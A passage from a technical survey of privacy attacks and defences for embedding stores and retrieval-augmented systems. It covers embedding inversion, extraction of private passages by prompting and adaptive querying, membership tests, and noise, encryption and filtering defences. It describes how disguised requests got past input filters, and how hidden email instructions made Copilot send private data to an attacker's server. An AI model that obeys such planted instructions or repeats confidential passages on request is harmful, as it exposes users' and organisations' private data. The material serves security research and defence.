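| Biomedical abstracts | 127.4 | 35.7 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| News articles | 128.0 | 34.8 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The scores fall as the texts get longer, but length can't fully explain the drop. Seputis and colleagues found that this attack model worked best on familiar web text of about 128 tokens, the length for which Morris and colleagues had trained it. On 32-token web passages, it recovered only 4.8 percent exactly. So the low scores for news and biomedical texts must come partly from the unfamiliar material. Elaasar and Lopes's results are consistent with this, since their exact-match rates for text-embedding-3-small varied about fivefold among texts with similar numbers of characters.

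Seputis and colleagues got lower scores on the longer texts, which also makes the original results look optimistic. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used versions of the attack model that had more training than the published one, and they note that some of the original samples contained as few as 90 texts.

The attacks that need less data differ in how much their scores drop on unfamiliar subjects. ALGEN's score on OpenAI embeddings of search passages fell from 24 to 19 when its generator had trained on a different collection of web text. Zero2Text has no training stage, and so no familiar subject to depend on. It scored almost the same on medical abstracts (25) as on web passages (26), but both scores are low.

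These studies do not show how many names or diagnoses an attacker could recover from a passage of ordinary length. The 89 percent for full names comes from notes of 32 tokens, where a name is a substantial part of the text, and it may not hold for a two-page discharge letter. However, the measurements are best read as lower bounds, because the attack models are small and an embedding has room for much more text than these attacks recover. Morris and colleagues found that more searching always helped, and Kim and colleagues generally got better results from a larger language model.

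Short texts are clearly exposed already. Vec2Text recovered 66 percent of the Quora questions exactly. Many stores contain short texts such as headings, chat messages or single entries from a form. A hosted database also receives an embedding of every question that users ask, and questions are usually short. A dishonest host might therefore learn more about what an organisation's staff search for than about the documents they search.

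### Fluent guesses and the baseline

A language model can write a plausible hospital note without any embedding, so these attacks need a baseline as much as the census attack did. The attacker may know that the store belongs to a children's hospital, or may have read other passages from it, and the baseline guess should use the same knowledge.

A guess made without the embedding would score close to zero on exact matches. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not test such a guess, so they can't say how much the language model's learned patterns contributed. Those patterns surely helped with the repetitive health questions. But a guess that ignored the embedding would be the same for all 800 questions, so it could match only those with identical wording. The attack had to use the embedding to name the right disease in each question.

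Passwords give a cleaner test because grammar and context provide little help. Seputis and colleagues embedded 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak with OpenAI's older model and attacked the embeddings with Vec2Text. They recovered 36 percent of the easy passwords, such as "josue12", 22 percent of the medium ones, and 4 percent of the hard ones, many of which were long, meaningless strings. The same attack on GTR-base embeddings recovered none.

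Baselines for word overlap are higher. In Chen and colleagues' tests, random vectors produced ROUGE-L scores of 7 for general web text and 12 for a set of short sentences. Kim and colleagues got about 10 for medical abstracts after adding heavy random noise to the embeddings, compared with 26 for intact embeddings from the same OpenAI model. Both attacks therefore recovered real information. But a random vector is a weak baseline because it decodes to text on an arbitrary subject. A stricter test would decode the embedding of a different passage from the same store and count how many of the target's words still appear.

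Token F1 needs even more caution because it counts shared words in any order. In Morris and colleagues' main test, an older method that recovers unordered words scored 51 on token F1 but only 0.3 on BLEU, and it recovered no text exactly. A token F1 of 50 to 60 for zero-shot inversion is therefore not impressive by itself, although those scores came from different test texts. Measures of general similarity can be even less informative. Elaasar and Lopes also used BERTScore, which compares texts by the meaning of their words in context. It stayed between 87 and 98 for all the ordinary prose, while the exact-match rate ranged from 8 to 47 percent.

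The weakest evidence comes from language models acting as judges. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each reconstructed Enron email leaked "any information" about the original, and it answered yes more than 80 percent of the time for every embedding model. But GPT-4 might answer yes to a vague sentence about energy trading for many Enron emails. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues, who report a similar score, subtract how often the judge would say yes to a reconstruction of a different email from the company. Individual examples are more convincing. One of Zhang and colleagues' reconstructions mentions St Lucie and a picture that is making money, both of which are in the original and neither of which anyone would guess just from knowing that the sender worked at Enron.

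The diagnoses that vec2vec recovered might also be guessable without embeddings. Hospital patients often have several conditions, some of them very common. An attacker who listed the ten most common diagnoses for everyone might be right for a large share of patients. Vec2vec did better than untranslated vectors, but that does not prove it would do better than this list.

The best evidence of harm is therefore the recovery of details that an outsider could not predict from the rest of the store, such as names, exact dates and rare diagnoses. These details are like the census residents who differ from everyone else on their block. By this standard, Vec2Text's recovery of full names is the most serious result, because someone without the embedding would almost never guess a full name. ALGEN's score of 14 for dates is much less alarming.

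A fluent reconstruction can also mislead the attacker. Kim and colleagues reconstructed a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. The reconstruction correctly names the protocol and its purpose but adds that it is the most widely used in the industry, which the original text does not mention. An attacker cannot tell the recovered fact from the invented one unless the reconstruction's embedding perfectly matches the stored one. Re-embedding the reconstruction can expose such errors in short texts. An operator can make a perfect match impossible by adding noise to the stored embeddings, although *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that removes much of the noise first.

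## Recovering documents from the answers of retrieval systems

Researchers have copied most of the contents of several small retrieval stores just by asking questions and reading the answers. Most outsiders have only this kind of access, whereas a thief with a copy of the stored embeddings can work on them without interference.

A retrieval system puts passages into a language model's input next to the user's question, so the model can leak text that was never in its training data. It can quote a passage as easily as summarise it. The operator's instructions, the passages and the question all reach the model as text, so a user's request to see the passages can override an instruction to keep them private. A leak can also happen without an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a hypothetical medical assistant that answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy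 and includes details from a patient's confidential file.

### Making the model repeat its passages

In the simplest attack, the attacker directly asks the system for the passages. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, extracted private text from retrieval stores this way. They also found that retrieval made models leak less of their own training data. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, succeeded against 25 custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people build on OpenAI's service, including some for finance and medicine. A later version of their paper, *Scalable Data Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, reports word-for-word extraction from many open models and finds that larger models are easier to exploit.

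Each request in these attacks has one part that steers the search towards certain passages and another that tells the model to reproduce them. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured the two parts separately, allowing 200 queries per attack. They express leakage as a share of the most passages that 200 queries could have fetched, which may be far less than the whole store. It is roughly the product of two rates:

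leakage ≈ coverage × compliance.

Coverage is the number of different passages the searches fetched, as a share of the same maximum. Compliance is the share of queries whose answer reproduced a large part of at least one fetched passage.

One attack on a store of Enron emails achieved 88.4 percent coverage, 100 percent compliance and 88.3 percent leakage when the system used Gemini 3 Flash. With DeepSeek-V3, coverage was 75.4 percent but compliance was only 12 percent, and leakage fell to 6.8 percent. An attack with different wording achieved 64.4 percent leakage with DeepSeek-V3, so a model that leaks little under one attack may leak much more under another. Models that were generally better at following instructions tended to leak more (correlation 0.58).

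### Choosing each question from earlier answers

Similar questions fetch the same passages, so an attacker who wants the whole store must keep finding questions that fetch new ones. The first attacks used fixed lists of questions or web text. Adaptive attacks use what they have already recovered. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automates this with an open language model, which writes new queries guided by keywords from earlier answers. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a language model to write queries. It changes words in a recovered passage until the altered text's embedding is far from the embeddings of the original passage and of the queries already made from it, then sends the altered text as the next query. The attacker measures distance with their own embedding model, so they don't need to know which one the target uses.

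Simple probability gives an idea of how coverage should grow. Suppose a store has N passages, each query fetches k of them, and every passage is equally likely to come up. A given passage escapes t queries with probability (1 − k/N)^t, so the expected share of the store that the attacker has reached is

1 − (1 − k/N)^t.

If the store holds 1,000 passages and each query returns three, the attacker has retrieved half the passages after 231 queries and 90 percent after 767. The number of unseen passages halves every 231 queries, so each new passage takes more queries to find than the last.

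Coşğun and colleagues attacked five systems, each with 1,000 documents. The last column shows what the attack would have recovered if the unseen part had kept halving as quickly as it did at first.

| Documents | Queries to recover half | Queries in full test | Recovered | Expected from steady halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ (biomedical) | 997 | 2,000 | 69.7% | 75% |
| Mini-Wikipedia | 942 | 2,000 | 68.5% | 77% |
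| Neural Bridge RAG | 453 | 2,000 | 79.3% | 95% |
| TREC-COVID (research papers) | 219 | 1,000 | 92.1% | 96% |
| SciDocs (research papers) | 208 | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96% |

Four of the five attacks slowed more than steady halving predicts. Some passages are probably never the closest match to anything the attacker sends. The table also counts a document as recovered if the copy's ROUGE-L score against the original exceeds 50, so a copy with substantial gaps can qualify.

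These stores are small. The number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the size of the store, because t queries that each return at most k passages can return no more than k × t in total. The SciDocs attack recovered 500 documents in 208 queries, or 2.4 per query. At that rate, recovering half of a million-passage store would take about 208,000 queries. Dinur and Nissim's attacker also needs many answers, but only because each answer combines many people's records.

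### Piecing together answers to ordinary questions

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called IKEA that asks only questions an ordinary user might ask, because a request to repeat passages looks suspicious. The attacker starts from the store's general subject and asks about related concepts. If a concept leads to a refusal or an irrelevant answer, the attacker avoids similar ones. After a useful answer, the attacker moves to a concept related to that answer but as far as possible from the previous question.

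Wang and colleagues write that IKEA extracts over 91 percent of text chunks, but this is not a share of the store. Their measure, extraction efficiency, divides the number of different documents extracted by the number of places in the search results. If the system passes four documents to the model for each question, as in the setup they describe, 256 questions provide 1,024 places. The efficiency scores then imply these shares of each store:

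| Store | Rows | Efficiency | Documents reached | Share of store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon encyclopedia | 1,270 | 0.61 | 625 | 49% |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 0.58 | 594 | 4% |
| Harry Potter questions | 26,000 | 0.67 | 686 | 3% |
| Medical consultations | 112,000 | 0.87 | 891 | 0.8% |
| Open-domain passages | 5.33 million | 0.65 | 666 | 0.01% |

An attack can also reach a document without recovering its text. The literal overlap between the answers IKEA obtained and the documents was only 13 to 30 out of 100. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a similar attack, RAGCrawler, which builds a map of the people, things and relationships mentioned in the answers and asks about the parts that look incomplete. It reached 66.8 percent of a store on average with 1,000 queries. When Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler on their five systems, it reached between 38 and 84 percent of the documents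 but recovered the wording of at most 1 percent.

Paraphrases can still be valuable to a competitor. Wang and colleagues built a partial substitute for a 1,000-entry Pokémon store from the answers to 512 questions, none of which asked for a document. A system using the substitute was a poor product. It got 43 percent of multiple-choice questions right, while the original system scored above 90 percent in a separate test.

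For private documents, the baseline is the answer the same language model would give without the store. Wang and colleagues illustrate IKEA with a question about how genetic disorders manifest, which any chatbot could answer from general knowledge. They recognised this problem and also tested stores of recent documents that the model could not have been trained on. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* uses the baseline as part of an attack. The attacker asks the target and an ordinary language model the same questions, then trains a classifier on the differences to find the parts of an answer that came from private documents. This method was more than 90 percent accurate when the store covered a single field. An operator could run the same comparison to find which answers reveal information that an ordinary model's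 answers would not.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

Some attackers already have a document and want to know only whether the store contains it. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) introduced such a membership test for retrieval stores, using nothing but the system's answers. Later tests take several approaches:

- *Generating Is Believing* (2024) compares the system's answer with the document, since the two should be more alike if the store contains it.
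- *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) hides some of the document's words and checks whether the system can fill them in.
- Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask natural questions that the system can answer only if it has the document.

Naseh and colleagues' test for whether a document is in the store takes 30 questions and costs less than $0.02 per document. With false alarms on 1 percent of absent documents, it detected about twice as many stored documents as earlier tests did. Simple detectors flagged the queries of earlier methods up to 76 times as often as those of this test.

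Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is high for an attacker who tests many documents. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 documents, one of which is in the store. About ten of the others will raise a false alarm, so even if the test always detects a stored document, only about one alarm in eleven will be correct. An alarm is much more likely to be correct if the attacker already had good reason to suspect that particular document was in the store. The false-alarm rate may also be higher in a store of similar documents, because a stored follow-up letter can answer questions about a first letter that isn't there.

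Someone who holds a patient's discharge letter already knows the person was a patient, so finding the letter in the hospital's store reveals little. Finding an employee's email in a store that investigators built for a fraud case would reveal much more.

### What filters and refusals achieved

Filters on incoming questions work well against blunt requests. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested a system that used DeepSeek-V3 and financial documents, with a language model screening each question for bad intent. Leakage fell below 1 percent for five of the six attacks and to 2 percent for the other. When they disguised the request for passages as a reasoning task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6 percent, slightly above the highest rate for the undisguised requests with no filter. Adding an output filter, which blocks answers that overlap too much with the passages, reduced the highest rate to 30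 percent.

General-purpose moderation gave less protection. Coşğun and colleagues protected their five systems with Llama Guard, a model that screens questions and answers for unsafe content. It blocked between 1 and 41 percent of their queries, but the attack recovered between 51 and 96 percent of the documents. Llama Guard was not designed to detect extraction, so these results are weak evidence of how a specialised filter would perform.

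Ordinary questions get past even specialised filters. Wang and colleagues combined an intent detector, a keyword filter and an instruction to the model not to leak. These defences reduced the efficiency of three older attacks to zero, but IKEA's efficiency on the medical store was 0.88 with them and 0.87 without them. An output filter lowered it only to 0.85. The input defences made answers modestly worse for honest users of the Pokémon store. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 94 to 92 percent, and the similarity of written answers to the correct ones fell from 67 to 57.

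Wang and colleagues also trained a detector on whole sequences of questions. It caught nearly every session of two older attacks, but only 3 percent of IKEA sessions when set to flag 1 percent of honest sessions by mistake. When set to flag 10 percent by mistake, a rate few operators could tolerate, it caught 24 percent of IKEA sessions.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared four defences against six attacks. One defence discards passages whose cosine similarity to the question falls below a threshold. It works against attacks that send unnatural text, because such text is not very similar to anything in the store. A threshold of 0.3 affected the IKEA attack much less. Thresholds of 0.5 and above stopped nearly all the attacks but also made the system miss many passages that honest users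 needed.

Summarising was the only defence in that comparison that made every attack reproduce less of the documents. The operator tells the model to summarise what is relevant to the question instead of quoting it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which a separate model summarises the passages before the main model sees them. This cut leakage considerably but made the answers less faithful to the documents. A summary may also keep the fact that most needs protecting, such as a diagnosis.

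Refusals protected against some attacks better than others. Instructing the model not to reveal private text reduced leakage from most attacks, but had much less effect on IKEA. Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared ways of asking for the passages and found that telling the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded least often, which they attribute to safety mechanisms already built into the models. A plain request succeeded more often, and detailed step-by-step instructions succeeded most often. Safety training seems to have taught these models to recognise a well-known form of attack more than to protect the passages.

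### Query limits and access rules

A limit on queries caps how much an attacker can copy, however good the questions are. If each query fetches three passages, 200 queries can expose at most 600. That is 60 percent of a store with 1,000 passages but only 0.06 percent of a store with a million. In practice, a low daily allowance led Qi, Zhang and colleagues to use only 100 questions in their tests of GPTs. However, an attacker can get around a limit by waiting or opening more accounts, and someone who wants a single patient's letter may need only one good question.

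An operator can instead limit how much information the answers reveal. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that counts each answer against a budget and tests it on a table of ten expense records. The attacker tried to find a hidden maximum between 0 and 2,047 by asking whether any value exceeded a chosen threshold. Each answer halves the range, so 11 questions are enough to find the number exactly. The owner's budget allowed only six questions, which left 32 possible values, and still gave access to all 18 facts that the task required. A tighter budget allowed four questions, which left 128 possible values, but gave access to only 12 of the facts. This kind of accounting is easy for yes-or-no questions about a table but much harder for a paragraph of prose, because it can reveal any number of facts.

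Access rules offer firmer protection if the system applies them before the search, because a model cannot repeat a passage it never received, however the request is worded. This protection depends on setting the permissions correctly. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails, chats and files, shows employees only what they already have permission to see. According to the security experts John cites, that is often far too much. A forgotten file that the whole company can open used to be hard to find, but an assistant can bring it up in reply to an innocent question. Tighter permissions fix this, but permissions that are too tight leave honest employees with incomplete answers.

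### Leaks in deployed systems

The attack on 25 custom GPTs shows that attackers can extract documents from real products by asking questions. The recent reports about Copilot describe a different attack, in which the attacker needs no account and tricks the system into using somebody else's access rights. Per-user access rules therefore don't help. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) includes this "confused-deputy" behaviour among privacy attacks on retrieval systems.

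AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains how the attacks worked. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the victim doesn't have to open it. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary question, the search fetches the email along with other material. Copilot then follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker's server through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November 2026.

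Two other flaws required more from the victim or more preparation. SearchLeak combined three bugs and put a user's inbox and stored files at risk after one click, according to *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch used malicious links and planted false entries in Copilot's long-term memory. Microsoft has fixed CoSnitch too.

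Security researchers found all three flaws, although some headlines mention hackers. Cato AI Labs found ReLeak, and the security company Varonis found the other two. Cato knew of no real attack that had used ReLeak. The reports show that outsiders could have stolen documents from a widely used product, but not that anyone did. They also do not measure how much of a store an attacker could have taken. The closest figures come from laboratory tests, where the highest recovery rates involved 1,000 documents, small open models and an allowance of at least 1,000 queries.

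## Noise, differential privacy and encryption for retrieval stores

The 2020 Census added noise to its published figures, scaled to the most that one record could change them. This limited what anyone could learn about one person. The operator of a retrieval store could add noise to the stored embeddings, to protect against a dishonest host or a thief, to the answers, to protect against people who query the store, or to both.

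### Census-strength noise in an embedding

Many embedding models give every embedding a length of 1. Two such vectors are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions, at a distance of 2. Replacing one passage with another can therefore move its stored embedding by at most 2, which is the sensitivity Δ. The 2020 redistricting data had a total budget of ρ = 2.63. Rearranging the Bureau's formula gives the noise that an embedding would need for the same budget:

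σ = Δ/√(2ρ) = 2/√5.26 ≈ 0.87.

The operator adds a separate random number with a standard deviation of 0.87 to each coordinate. An embedding from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small has 1,536 coordinates and a length of 1. The noise vector added to it has a length of about 0.87 × √1,536, or 34.

The noise harms search less than this ratio implies, because most of it is at right angles to the question's embedding and doesn't affect the similarity score. The part that does has a standard deviation of 0.87, which still makes search nearly useless because scores cannot exceed 1. Suppose the right passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 999 others have 0.3. With the noise added, the right passage ranks first about 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for a random pick.

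The same noise would change a count of a million people by about one part in a million, because a count grows with the population while the most that one person can change it stays the same. An embedding represents a single passage, so replacing that passage can change the whole embedding. If the operator published only the average of 10,000 embeddings, the noise vector would have a length of 0.0034 and the average would be almost exact, but nobody could use it to find a particular letter.

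Better settings cannot remove the conflict between privacy and search. A search works only if the host can tell passages apart, and under a strong privacy guarantee it can hardly do so.

### Lighter noise

Researchers have therefore tried much smaller amounts of noise. Morris and colleagues added noise to 768-coordinate embeddings from GTR-base and attacked them with Vec2Text, using ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score that reaches 1 when the top ten results are in the best possible order. For embeddings of length 1, the table adds calculations of the ρ that each noise level implies and of how often an attacker would choose correctly between two candidate texts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.875.

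| Noise per coordinate | Search score | BLEU of recovered text | Implied ρ | Right choice between two texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 2,000,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 20,000 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 200 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 2 | 60% |

Noise of 0.01 lowered the search score by only 2 percent and ruined the recovered text, so it looked like a good compromise. It became the usual setting in later work. But Morris and colleagues described it as a defence against "naive" attacks and warned that an attacker might do better by training on noisy embeddings.

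That compromise gave little formal privacy protection. With noise of 0.01, the implied ρ is several thousand times the census budget. Noise of 0.1 makes search useless, yet an attacker with a shortlist of two texts would still almost always choose the right one. Vec2Text was trained only on clean embeddings, so its failure at these noise levels shows a weakness in Vec2Text rather than strong protection from the noise.

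Zero-shot inversion, which searches for the text whose embedding is closest to the target, is less affected by noise. Zhang and colleagues got a token F1 of 50 to 60 at a noise level of 0.01, about the same as at 0.001. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the differences between the candidate texts' embeddings, so it seldom changes which candidate is closest. Their attacker could also run the embedding model without the noise.

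*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, from August 2026, studies a harder case for the attacker, who can embed texts only through an interface that adds fresh noise each time. Vec2Text then compares a noisy embedding of the target with a noisy embedding of its guess, so the difference contains noise from both. With 768 coordinates and a noise standard deviation of 0.01 in each, the combined noise has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the target's noise alone. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks and the corrector increasingly responds to noise.

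The solution is to train a neural network to remove noise before the attack begins. Normally this would require clean embeddings to learn from. But if the noise is Gaussian and the attacker knows its size, a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the network's expected error from noisy embeddings alone. For a network h, a noisy embedding y and d coordinates, the estimate is

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ².

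The first term measures how far the network moves the embedding. The second contains the divergence, div h(y), which sums how strongly each output coordinate responds to a small change in the matching input coordinate. A network that changes nothing has a first term of 0 and a divergence of d, so the formula gives dσ², which is the noise left in the embedding. The attacker can estimate σ to within about 1 percent by embedding one text ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

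The researchers trained the attack on up to seven million texts, then fine-tuned the noise remover and the text generator together. These are the results for GTR-base on texts of up to 32 tokens, with noise of 0.01 except in the first row:

| Attack | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 58.1 |
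| Denoising-aware inversion | 48.8 | 77.2 |

The new attack therefore recovers most of the text that the noise had hidden. On a second embedding model, GTE-base, it reached a token F1 of 63, compared with 76 for clean embeddings. On medical exam questions, a kind of text absent from its training, it scored 77, compared with 85. Doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered the GTR-base score only to 72, so small changes in the noise give an operator almost no extra protection.

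These are word-overlap scores for short texts, as in most earlier tests. In the same study, zero-shot inversion of noisy GTR-base embeddings scored a token F1 of only 15, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 54, and the difference is unexplained. But either attack is enough to show that noise of 0.01 cannot be relied on.

Rounding has a similar weakness. Seputis and colleagues rounded each coordinate to 8 bits, which barely affected search. Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 on argumentative texts and from 36 to 27 on short Quora questions. They warned that an attacker who knew the rounding rule could adapt. A rounded embedding of 768 coordinates still has 6,144 bits, about 13 times the maximum needed to encode a 32-token text. Rounding is also deterministic, so an attacker can round the embedding of each guess in the same way and still confirm an exact match.

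### Guarantees that depend on distance

A weaker form of differential privacy, known as metric differential privacy, tries to match the guarantee to what search needs. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, use a version in which the limit depends on the distance d between two inputs x and x′:

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O].

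At ε = 10, the probability of any set of outputs can differ by a factor of at most 2.72 between two embeddings at a distance of 0.1. This limit rises to about 22,000 at a distance of 1 and 485 million at the maximum distance of 2. The host may then struggle to tell apart two letters that differ only in a test result, but it can easily tell a letter about HIV from one about parking, and many patients want to keep the subject itself secret.

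This ε is therefore not comparable with the one for a census. The standard way to meet the condition is to add noise with density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of the noise vector z. In n dimensions, the average length is n/ε, which is about 77 for GTR-base at ε = 10. That much noise should destroy search among embeddings of length 1, but in Tsai and colleagues' test on financial questions at ε = 10, the search score fell only from 33.6 to 21.7. They must have used less noise or longer embeddings, and in both cases the guarantee is weaker than ε = 10 suggests for embeddings of length 1.

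Their own method varies the amount of noise by coordinate. The data owner first names a concept to protect, such as diseases. The software takes sentences that mention it, copies them without the sensitive words, and identifies which coordinates distinguish the two versions. It then adds more noise to those coordinates and less to the rest. The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered sensitive words from hospital notes at ε = 10.

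| Detail | No noise | Equal noise | Concept-aware noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88.4% | 43.4% | 28.5% |
| Age | 58.5% | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| Disease | 70.4% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Symptom | 82.8% | 38.2% | 29.4% |

Concept-aware noise protected every detail better than equal noise did and harmed search slightly less, though its score of 23.5 on the financial questions was still a loss of 30 percent. At ε = 20, search was nearly back to normal, but much of the leakage had returned. The attack recovered 53 percent of the sensitive words in those texts, compared with 77 percent without noise.

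The figures for sex also lack a baseline. Random guessing would be right about half the time, compared with 28.5 percent for the attack. The attack's failure to produce the correct word therefore doesn't prove that the embedding hides the patient's sex.

The measured protection also depends on the attack. On a set of short sentences, concept-aware noise at ε = 10 cut Vec2Text's success rate from 60 to 19 percent, but a much simpler attack that only predicts which words are present still succeeded 30 percent of the time. Tsai and colleagues did not test any attack that removes the noise first.

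The formal guarantee is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper calls it comparable to the guarantee for equal noise, up to a constant, but that constant is in the exponent and can be as large as 1,000 with the paper's settings. Coordinates outside the concept can receive almost no noise, so anything the owner forgot to name may have little protection.

### Letting groups of passages vote

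Noise works better in answers, because an answer can combine many passages as a count combines many people. In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed a system that does this one token (roughly a word) at a time.

The system fetches the most relevant passages and divides them at random into groups. It gives each group, along with the question, to a separate copy of the language model, and each copy predicts the next word. The system counts these predictions as votes, adds noise to the counts and outputs the word with the highest noisy count. All the copies then continue from that word. Each passage belongs to only one group, so replacing it can change at most one vote.

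Suppose there are 50 groups and the operator uses ε = 1 for a word. Changing one vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so Laplace noise on each count needs a scale of 2 votes. Koga and colleagues use a more efficient method, but the effect is similar. If a user asks which drug doctors usually prescribe for a rash, 40 groups might propose one drug and 10 another. The noise would reverse that result about once in 800,000 tries.

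Now suppose the user asks for a named patient's diagnosis, which appears in one letter. One group proposes the diagnosis, and the other 49 propose a word such as "unknown". With the noise added, the system would choose the diagnosis about once in four billion tries. This protects the diagnosis from an attacker, but it also withholds it from the patient's doctor, who needs it and asks the same question.

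Koga and colleagues assume that each document comes from a different person. If 40 letters about one patient fall into 40 different groups, her diagnosis could win the vote by a wide margin.

Every word uses some of the privacy budget, so a long answer can use it up. In one example, the budget ran out after "The Great Gatsby is a", before the system could add "novel". Most of those words needed no private information. Koga and colleagues' improved version therefore compares the votes with the word the model would choose without any passages. If a noisy test finds enough agreement, the system uses that word and saves the budget for words where the passages make a difference. With this change, the system answered better than the language model alone at a budget of about ε = 10 for a single question.

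### A budget for many questions

A census publishes a fixed set of tables, whereas a retrieval store may answer questions for years. At ε = 10 per question, 100 questions would use ε = 1,000, which is worthless as a guarantee. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this accumulation by giving each document its own privacy budget. A question uses only the budgets of documents whose relevance exceeds a threshold, and the system retires a document once its budget is gone. The guarantee for each document then depends on how often questions retrieve it, regardless of how many questions are about other subjects.

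With a fixed threshold, some questions use the privacy budgets of many documents that the answer doesn't need. A second version sets the threshold separately for each question. It sorts documents into bands by relevance and keeps a noisy running count from the top band down. It stops when it has about enough documents, so those in lower bands use none of their budgets.

Wu and colleagues tried both versions with three language models, the largest with seven billion parameters. They used two sets of 100 unrelated questions and one set of 400 linked questions, all answered from about 20 million Wikipedia documents. In a fourth test, they put 100 patients' questions to a store of about 200,000 patient-doctor exchanges. They report that both versions answered hundreds of questions with reasonable accuracy within a total of about ε = 10, which none of the other private methods they tried could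 do.

One of those other methods resembles the census approach more closely. It used differential privacy to generate a set of artificial documents, which could then be used to answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. It would be the natural choice for a busy store if the artificial documents were good enough, but Wu and colleagues found that it did not match their own method's combination of privacy and accuracy.

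The tests favored per-document budgets because most of the documents retrieved in the two sets of unrelated questions came up for only one or two questions. If each document's budget allowed only two answers, a popular document in a real store might become unavailable within hours. A malicious user could also make documents unavailable on purpose by asking about them. The evidence on medical answers is also weak, because Wu and colleagues scored them with BERTScore, which gives high scores to most ordinary prose.

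A total of ε = 10 is also a loose guarantee. An attacker's test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate could in principle succeed 99.996 percent of the time, compared with at most 70 percent for the 2020 redistricting data. Real attacks may succeed much less often. Wu and colleagues report that their methods at ε = 10 stopped a recent attack that uses many questions to test whether a document is in the store. As with the attack on the 2020 Census system, this result gives only a lower bound on the risk.

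### Encryption and secret transformations

Encryption avoids the trade-off between noise and search quality, but it protects only against people without the key. Ordinary encryption of a stored database stops someone who steals the disk from reading it. It does little against a dishonest host, because the database software must decrypt the embeddings to search them.

Homomorphic encryption removes that weakness by letting a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Morris and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Donggyu Kim, Garam Lee and Sungwoo Oh to compare text embeddings this way. Cosine similarity suits the method because it needs only multiplication and addition when embeddings have length 1. In the simplest design, the operator encrypts both the stored embeddings and the question. The host calculates encrypted scores, which the operator decrypts to pick the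 best matches.

The main drawback of searching encrypted embeddings is the computing time. An ordinary vector database uses an index to avoid comparing each question with every passage, but a host that can't read the scores can't easily do this. With a million passages and 1,536 coordinates per embedding, one question requires about 1.5 billion multiplications, each far slower than on unencrypted numbers. The encryption prevents the host from learning the documents or the questions from the embeddings. It doesn't stop a user from extracting passages through the answers, because the operator decrypts the results and passes the text to the language model as usual.

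Secret transformations take much less computation. One proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1. A secret rotation of the whole space is harder to undo. It leaves every similarity unchanged, so search works as before, but the attacker can no longer compare a guess with the target directly.

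The rotation helps most against a thief who has the vectors and nothing else, because it is safe only while the attacker knows none of the texts. In 1,536 dimensions, an attacker who knows 1,536 texts with sufficiently different embeddings can calculate the rotation exactly. ALGEN's method of fitting a matrix to leaked pairs of texts and vectors could approximate it with fewer. A host might obtain such pairs by recognising public documents in the store or by getting the operator to add documents.

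### Shadow queries

Feng and colleagues propose storing embeddings of questions that each document could answer, instead of embeddings of the documents themselves. A language model writes the questions for each document. The software groups them by meaning, picks one from each of ten groups and stores the embeddings of these "shadow queries" in random order. A real question then matches a similar shadow query, and a separate list shows which document that query belongs to. The random order helps only if the operator keeps this list from the host.

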